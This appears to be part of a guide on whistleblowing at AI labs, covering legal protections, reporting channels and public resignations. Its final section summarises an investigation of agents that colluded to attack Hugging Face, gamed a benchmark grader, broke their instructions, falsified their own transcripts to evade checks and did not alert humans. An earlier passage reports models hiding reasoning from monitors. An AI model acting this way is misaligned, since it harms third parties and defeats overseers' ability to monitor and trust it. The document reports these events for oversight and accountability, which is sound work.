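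The directive treats retaliation differently from American law. If a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, without requiring evidence of a link between the two. The employer must then prove that it had other, justified grounds.

It is also the only law in the table that protects some disclosures to the press. The person must normally have reported to an authority first, whether or not they reported internally before that, and received no appropriate response in time. They may go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably fail to act, or that reporting to one would expose them to retaliation.

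The engineer's main obstacles are where they work and what they report. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer dismissed in Dublin or Paris could probably use it, but one dismissed in California probably could not. The report also has to concern a breach of the AI Act. The act requires companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The engineer may therefore have a breach to report if the unmonitored agents ran on a model the lab already sells in Europe. If they ran on a research prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, the lab would have a good argument that the act did not apply.

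The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. An engineer in California can send it information, but doing so doesn't necessarily give the engineer legal protection.

### Listed companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting fraud, protects employees of companies that have registered their shares for public trading or have to file reports with the SEC. A US stock market listing therefore brings Anthropic's staff under the act once its registration takes effect, but a confidential draft filing does not. Staff at Meta and Google DeepMind already have this protection because Meta and DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are listed.

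The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections did not always cover employees of subsidiaries such as DeepMind. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department, which hears these complaints first, dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the law also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors.

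But the act concerns fraud, and an unmonitored test isn't fraud. The engineer could use section 806 only by connecting the test to what the lab told investors. If a listed lab's annual report said that software monitors every dangerous test, and the engineer knew this was false, the engineer could report suspected deception of shareholders to the SEC. An employee who forecasts that next year's model will be uncontrollable is in an even weaker position, unless the company has told investors the opposite of what its own staff believe.

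### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover many more people than SB 53. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so it would cover staff and independent contractors at companies that only use AI, as well as those at the labs.

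Under the bill, employees could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers the part about danger particularly significant because a technology can create serious risks before legislators have prohibited anything. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* judges the bill better than SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while still protecting employers' legitimate interests, such as trade secrets.

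This bill would cover the engineer fairly well. The managers heard about the missing monitoring and let the run finish, which looks like a failure to respond. The engineer would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, and the absence of any damage would count against that. A theft risk might be easier to show, because the lapse need only be one that "could potentially" let someone acquire the technology. If the monitoring also guarded the model's files, the engineer could report the gap as a security vulnerability. The bill would protect a report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress, but not a call to a journalist.

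An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury, a step that the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* stresses. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims. In the bill, that period applies to the lawsuit, which an employee can file only after complaining to the department. The complaint itself follows the procedure of an aviation safety law, which gives employees 90 days. An engineer who relied on the six-year period and waited six months to complain might find that the claim had lapsed.

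None of this is law yet. The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. As of 1 December, Congress had not settled the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. If the protections do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to start again in the next one.

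### Criticisms of the bill

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch want Congress to pass the bill and have proposed changes to it. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, and two of the three work or have worked with a think tank that studies AI risk. They identify three gaps.

**The bill protects employees only after they have made a report.** A lab could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who made a protected report, but it could still ask everyone to sign one. Employees who don't know that it is unenforceable may stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office that found this effect. They propose copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17 by making it unlawful to impose such an agreement at all. OpenAI's exit papers are a good argument for this. By Altman's account, the company never took back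 anyone's equity, but the threat alone gave people a strong reason to keep quiet.

**The bill leaves out people whom the lab does not pay.** If an evaluator at METR reported that a lab had misrepresented test results, the lab could end METR's access without breaking the bill's rule against retaliation, because the lab isn't the evaluator's employer. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends covering third parties that assess AI risks. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a lab's private systems under a written agreement. But a lab may have good reasons to end an outsider's access, such as a breach of security rules, and a court would have to tell those cases apart from retaliation.

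**The bill does not mention equity.** It awards double back pay, and courts disagree about whether shares count as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, a California case which held that stock options are not wages, but they still think the bill probably lets an employee recover vested equity. The text supports this reading because it forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, which would cover a lab cancelling a former employee's shares. Kokotajlo would probably have had a claim if his disclosures fell within the bill. An employee dismissed halfway through a vesting schedule has the most to lose from the gap, because a court might treat the unvested shares as too speculative to value.

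Gitau and colleagues focus their longer analysis mostly on the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal workers only have to report a danger to be protected under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Under the AI bill, an insider might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and no court has defined an appropriate response. The engineer's managers could hold one meeting about monitoring the next day and claim to have responded. This seems a more serious flaw than any of the three gaps, because it affects the people and reports that the bill is meant to cover. The requirement of a reasonable belief makes the flaw less serious, since an employee who was wrong about the company's response would not automatically lose protection.

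Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to protect employees who refuse an unlawful order, to stop employers from using a worker's visa to retaliate, and to fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. The visa proposal matters at AI labs because many employees can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them, so dismissal can mean leaving the country. An order to pay them double salary three years later would come too late to prevent that.

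Their case for temporary relief is weaker. They argue that the bill helps employees only after retaliation has occurred and should let them keep their jobs during litigation. The aviation law whose procedure the bill borrows already allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. An employer's objection doesn't suspend the order. However, the department may take months to reach that finding.

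Lastly, they propose protecting disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They call such protection unprecedented in American law. Most private-sector statutes don't offer it, but in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld whistleblower protection for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. The stronger objection is that regulators usually have a duty to keep a lab's secrets, while journalists have none. A compromise that protected disclosing a danger, but not technical details or customers' data, would suit a case like the engineer's.

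### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that in the preceding weeks she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing at AI companies, but no public evidence shows which account is right.

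The short interval between the objections and the dismissal is equally consistent with retaliation and with a complaint that happened to arrive in the same month. OpenAI holds the documents that could show which explanation is right, such as the investigation file, managers' messages and records of how the company treated other people accused of the same thing. A court can order a company to produce them, but only after the former employee has sued and paid for a lawyer.

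She might lose such a case before anyone examined the company's motive. Child-safety concerns about a chatbot would seldom meet SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. The older California statute would cover her internal objections if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, but not if she only thought it unwise. Had the federal bill been in force, it could have covered a substantial and specific danger to children's health if she could also point to the company's failure to respond.

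If her objections did qualify, the rules on proof would help her considerably. Under SB 497, a 2023 law, California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected reports. Gitau and colleagues want to add the same presumption to the federal bill. OpenAI could rebut the presumption with evidence of the alleged discrimination. Under the contributing-factor test, the executive would not have to disprove the company's reason entirely. If her objections and the complaint against her both influenced the decision, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the complaint alone.

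An employee who expects to report something can prepare for this argument. The engineer's dated record would prove that the managers knew about the warning before they acted against its author, but not why they acted. The engineer should therefore also keep their own performance reviews and any praise or criticism from before the night of the test, as far as a lawyer confirms this is allowed. A good review in March makes it harder for a lab to claim in June that the engineer's work had been poor all year.

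## Choosing between an internal report, a regulator, the press and a public resignation

The engineer who found the monitoring switched off now has a dated record and some idea of which reports the law protects, but still has to decide where to send a report. A lab can stop a test within minutes, a regulator can demand documents, and a newspaper can tell the public. With any of them, the engineer will have to give up some anonymity, detail or legal protection. The order matters too, because someone who has already complained to a manager under their own name is easy to identify as the source of a later anonymous report.

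### Reporting inside the company

In October 2024, after the outcry over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In January 2026, it replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy, which covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). They can go to a manager, HR, the legal department or the Compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts spoken or written anonymous reports. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but its staff can send that person questions through the line.

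OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. If the report concerns misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns an investigator who collects documents and interviews people. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. An "AI safety concern" goes to Compliance, which consults subject experts. Compliance may conclude that the right people are already handling the matter, or pass it up to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for finishing the review.

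If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the wording of the report would therefore matter a lot. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern, but counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. If the framework required monitoring, the managers broke it knowingly, so the engineer should call this an intentional violation and ask for an investigation.

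The engineer should also be careful with evidence. OpenAI treats removing documents from its systems as theft unless the law protects it, and lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Writing down the time of a conversation is much safer than forwarding the log to a private email account.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But OpenAI describes no way to appeal an outcome and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and it doesn't mention the monthly updates that California requires during an investigation. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down.

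Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside firm, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. This lets staff bypass one powerful person, which OpenAI's policy does not, but both recipients are executives. Anthropic has also promised internal and external reviews of how well the policy works, which AIWI considers a first among frontier labs.

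As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because it applied only to its own employees. This is a weak reason, since the public also relies on those employees to report dangers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also scored eight companies' arrangements in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Four scored 10 for anonymous reporting that lets investigators reply, and three scored zero. Only two scored above zero for using an outside provider to run a reporting channel. The scores predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision.

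### Whether staff know and trust these channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know of their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. AIWI's *AI Companies* also quotes anonymous survey answers. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no percentages, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff across the frontier labs and plans to publish a report.

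AIWI also cites two SEC figures. About 75% of the people behind successful cases in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, and so had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases it documented. If most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, so the second figure doesn't mean that an internal report is very likely to end in retaliation. There is still reason to be cautious about reporting internally, because a company can only punish a person it can identify.

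Internal reports can also do some good. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines. Perhaps the reports helped managers fix problems early, or perhaps well-run firms both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

AIWI suggests that an insider ask whether senior managers probably already know about the problem. If the engineer's two managers hid the missing monitoring from the head of safety, an internal report could get it fixed the same day. If the head of safety approved the run, they will mainly learn from the report who objects to it.

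### Talking to an evaluator

Raising a worry with outside evaluators can be risky, even for lab employees who speak to them as part of their jobs. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, describe how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

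Koch runs AIWI, and he and his co-authors wrote the article to argue against letting labs police themselves, so their account is not neutral. The public cannot tell from either side's statements what information was shared. But the case does show a gap in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith to an outside authority, meaning regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies, so the promise does not cover reports to METR or Redwood Research.

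### Regulators and legislators

OpenAI tells its staff that they may go to an outside authority at any time without informing the company. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees are otherwise still forbidden to reveal trade secrets.

**The California Attorney General** runs a whistleblower hotline, which OpenAI's policy lists as a place to report breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. State law requires the office to keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during its initial review. Its lawyers can then refer the report to another agency, subpoena the company or sue. An insider can make a subpoena much more effective by telling the lawyers exactly what to request, such as the log of a particular test run on a particular date. California has complained that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little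 more than public material, which is harder for a company to do when the request is that specific. The insider may hear nothing for months. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees, without identifying anyone.

**The EU AI Office** takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act through an encrypted online form, in any official EU language. According to the European Commission, people can stay anonymous while answering questions and receiving updates through a secure inbox. The AI Office can demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and can fine them. Anonymity matters more here than in California, because an engineer working in the US may have no legal protection for reporting to the AI Office.

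**Members of Congress** have no standard form or procedure for receiving disclosures. An insider usually contacts the staff of a member or a committee, who decide what to do with the information. A committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but a member acting alone can only request information. Turner and colleagues cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members who had asked about other incidents. Politicians can also make a disclosure public, and the insider has little control over when or how. Some are keen to hear from AI staff. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees" after Axios reported on employees' fears in November.

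The SEC is the only one of these recipients that may pay the whistleblower. The law firm Debevoise's guide *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) puts the award at 10 to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. An insider can claim an award anonymously by reporting through a lawyer. The SEC has become more relevant to AI labs since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in the autumn of 2026, but a tip has to concern securities law. Awards are also getting scarcer, with payouts falling steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

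### Where to get help

If there is time, an insider should speak to their own lawyer before using any of these channels. The company's lawyers can't fill this role because, as the National Whistleblower Center points out, they must act in the company's interest. The Center also advises insiders to be wary of internal channels.

AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialist charities and with lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants provide financial help. Psst.org, a nonprofit co-founded by the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, also supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

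AIWI's Third Opinion service is for people who are not sure they have found a problem. The insider and AIWI choose an independent expert together, and the insider asks the expert questions anonymously over a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether it is normal to run a hacking test overnight without monitoring. An answer would help with the hardest part of De George's evidence condition, which is showing that the company's policy was wrong. But the expert would know only what the engineer described, and could miss a second safeguard that the engineer had not noticed.

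### Speaking anonymously to a reporter

An insider and a journalist normally agree first on how the story may describe the insider. The journalist then looks for other people or documents to support the claim, asks the company for a reply, and decides with an editor what to print. The insider can reach a large audience this way but cannot control the story. A detail that makes the story convincing may also let the company identify who supplied it. The engineer would be an obvious suspect, having already warned two managers about the monitoring.

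The largest disclosure of this kind from the AI labs appeared in Axios on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control", according to the sources. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

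The sources' most specific claim, about chain of thought, was that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The labs' records could confirm or refute this, but Mills doesn't identify a model, test or date, or say how often it happened. Nobody can use a log to verify one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, or the fear that executives will put profits before safety, which is a judgement about people. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies, so it is unclear how many of her sources were employees.

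The number of sources probably protected each of them, since hundreds of people could have said the same things. It also helps explain why the claims are so general. A single source could have given readers a dated test result to check, but at much greater personal risk.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company responded to the claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic did respond to the idea of keeping dangerous models inside the labs, and the Hugging Face attack supports its point because the attack involved an unreleased prototype.

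### Resigning in public

Someone who resigns in public gives up anonymity, a salary and further access to evidence. In return, they can speak at length in their own words, and readers can see who they are and what they did at the company. Several people had done this before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in one week in February, a researcher left Anthropic, partly to write poetry about the world's situation, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns.

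Jacob Coxon drew far more attention on 8 September, when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

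Nearly all of this is forecast or judgement. Coxon described no particular test, broken rule or incident. His one factual claim was about what his colleagues believe, and he was in a good position to know. Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher at Anthropic, agreed in public that staff "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but put the chance below 10% over the next decade. He later clarified that, according to the company's risk report, present AI is unlikely to gain such power. Messages between employees, which The Irish Times obtained for *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), also support Coxon's claim. One employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Hubinger's statements and the messages show that the fear is real and fairly common at Anthropic, but not that most staff share Coxon's timescale.

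A spokesperson for Anthropic said that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and that it builds models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The statement did not contradict anything Coxon had written about his colleagues' beliefs, and he had not made a specific charge that the company could deny.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after more than three years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In his Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he argued that the company waits for failures and then repairs them. Financial Express quotes his view that incidents like the Hugging Face attack were "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wants labs to work like nuclear power plants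 or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also called for new science that would let people regain control of AI systems acting on their own.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, Robinson cited a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But his main claim, that such failures come from the company's culture, is a judgement that deserves attention because of the job he held. An outsider could check it by asking how often OpenAI had delayed a launch because a safety team objected. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. That reply describes decisions about particular models, while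 Robinson's complaint was about how people at the company work from day to day.

He also wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. An employee still at the lab might read this as a reason to leave, but it could equally be a reason to raise concerns between launches.

### Speaking together

Employees can also speak as a group without resigning. The "buy time" letter, titled "Pacing the Frontier", gained nearly 1,400 signatures by KSL's count. According to the wording quoted in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. That request is more cautious than the call to slow AI down that news reports often describe,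 and a person who thinks the labs should keep going for now could sign it.

Each added signature on a collective statement makes it harder for a company to single anyone out, but everyone who signs has to agree to the text, so it rarely contains an allegation.

A public resignation can put pressure on the labs even when the employee reveals nothing, because the labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire people. The Irish Times reports that after Coxon's posts, some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Others had formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards.

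Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, hosts videos under the name frominside.ai. Speakers can explain their reasons at more length on video than with a signature, but unless the producers disguise their faces and voices, they are as easy to identify as someone who resigns in public.

### Three situations

The best channel depends mostly on whether the harm is still happening and whether the insider has something other people can check.

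| Channel | Urgent danger | Past violation | General loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Best first step if someone can stop the danger at once | Useful if senior managers did not know | Worth trying, but easy to dismiss as a disagreement |
| Regulator or law enforcement | Alert at the same time | Usually the best choice | Little to investigate |
| Anonymous disclosure to the press | Too slow to be the first step | A fallback if officials do nothing, with less legal protection | Stronger with many sources |
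| Public resignation | Removes the insider when they are most needed | Identifies the witness | Suits a detailed argument |
| Collective statement | Too slow | Too general | Suits a shared worry, at lower personal risk |

Suppose the engineer notices at two in the morning that the unmonitored agents have reached a hospital's computers. An anonymous form is too slow, since OpenAI, for example, allows itself two business days to acknowledge one. The engineer should phone whoever can shut down the run, and give their name so that the person can call back. If the run continues, the engineer should call law enforcement, who can warn the hospital. Calling the hospital directly might be quicker, and with lives at risk the engineer may reasonably decide to do so, even though a hospital is not an authority under OpenAI's policy or most whistleblower laws.

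A past violation leaves the engineer more time. Suppose the test ended three months ago without damage, and the lab has since claimed in a system card that it monitored every run. The engineer should see a lawyer, then report the false claim to the California Attorney General, giving the run's name and date. Reporting internally first would let an honest lab correct its system card, but a dishonest one could use the time to prepare an explanation. If the engineer believes that senior managers already know, the engineer should go to the regulator first.

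An insider who has only lost confidence in a lab has less to offer an investigator. They can sign a letter and stay, which keeps their access and lets them raise concerns about the next test. Or they can leave and explain why, as Robinson did. Before publishing anything, they should identify which of their reasons a stranger could verify. If they have a dated example of a broken safety promise, they can send it to the Attorney General a week before their essay appears.

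## Investigating an incident with the lab's permission

An insider can tell the Attorney General which log to request, but reconstructing a large incident may take thousands of logs, and the lab usually holds nearly all of them. Outside experts who want to read them within weeks need the lab's consent and have to accept at least some of its terms. METR and Redwood Research accepted such terms in the summer of 2026, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's offices.

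### The agreement of 29 July

Eight days after OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the attack, it agreed to let in three investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them on a contract with METR. In their report, Wijk and colleagues list the seven questions covered by the agreement:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
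2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark, ExploitGym, contribute to their misbehaviour?

Questions 1 to 6 closely follow a general proposal METR had just published for investigating incidents. OpenAI asked for question 7. The question was reasonable, although its answer could also draw attention away from OpenAI's models and towards the test they were taking.

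The agreement limited the questions, dates and materials the investigation could cover. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigation's scope did not include checking whether a model had gained such access earlier. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, which is probably why Forlini gave 7 July as the starting date.

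The outside investigators had permission to study the agents' conduct but not to judge OpenAI's. They could not assess the extent of the security breach, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. They also could not look into the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' continued break-in at OpenAI itself after 13 July, or attacks on unrelated targets.

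METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. They state at the top of the report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had used nearly the same wording. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgment of what is important. Still, the statement gives a lab some reason not to cut too much, because a report without one would look suspicious.

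The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

### From two days to six

The investigators were due to spend two days on site. They started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them roughly 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In the draft they finished on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

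OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and they used the visit to test how complete the records were. They took 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agent in only three cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger test and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

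OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. Nothing suggests that it was hiding the rest, and the company itself confirmed the gap. But investigators who accepted its selection would have unknowingly described the attack from less than a third of the evidence.

For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. These were chosen by a simple search for ExploitGym agents that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the full set, though in six of those cases they could not find the exact action. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

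The extra visits changed the report a great deal. With nearly complete records, the investigators could work out who had written and read each message, and from that, how the agents' projects had developed. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier scan had missed. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from the last visit. Over the six days, the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

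The investigators and OpenAI then exchanged drafts until 24 August, and OpenAI suggested changes to the text as well as redactions. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, and confirming its claims was not part of their assignment.

### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the unreleased prototype, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

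The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. Some handed out work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have managed alone. The group never achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the program the agents believed would mark their work.

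Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, often reasoning that the task was impossible and that other agents were taking part in the attack. Ethical doubts occasionally affected what agents did. One agent refused to approve an email to the owner of a dataset because it would have been social engineering, an attempt to trick a person into giving access. The investigators also searched for agents that had thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

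At least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them, apparently as tests. Nearly all their reasoning about concealment concerned automated checks, and the investigators found very little about deceiving people, apart from a few cases such as agents attaching harmless descriptions to malicious files.

On question 2, the investigators report that OpenAI clearly told the agents which flaw they were allowed to use and warned them that any other approach would fail. The agents were therefore breaking their instructions when they looked for other ways to pass. On question 7, the benchmark contributed to the cheating. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

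An impossible test doesn't explain why a model would respond by attacking another company. That depends on how OpenAI trained the model, which the agreement excluded from the investigation. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This may explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the investigators weren't allowed to look into it.

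### How far the findings can be trusted

The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable findings because they come from nearly complete records, and the investigators tested how complete those records were. The findings about motives and deception are weaker. Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, often running to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers.

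These AI analysts made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to see events from the attackers' side. One analyst described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a disguised change to Hugging Face's private code, but did not make clear that this was malicious. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

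Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule out that it had misled them. This matters most for the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, since a dishonest analyst would have produced the same result. Using a model from another developer would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI would have been unlikely to send its confidential records to a competitor, but the investigators could perhaps have run an openly available model on OpenAI's machines, as Hugging Face did with its own logs. It is unclear whether such a model could have handled more than a thousand transcripts in six days.

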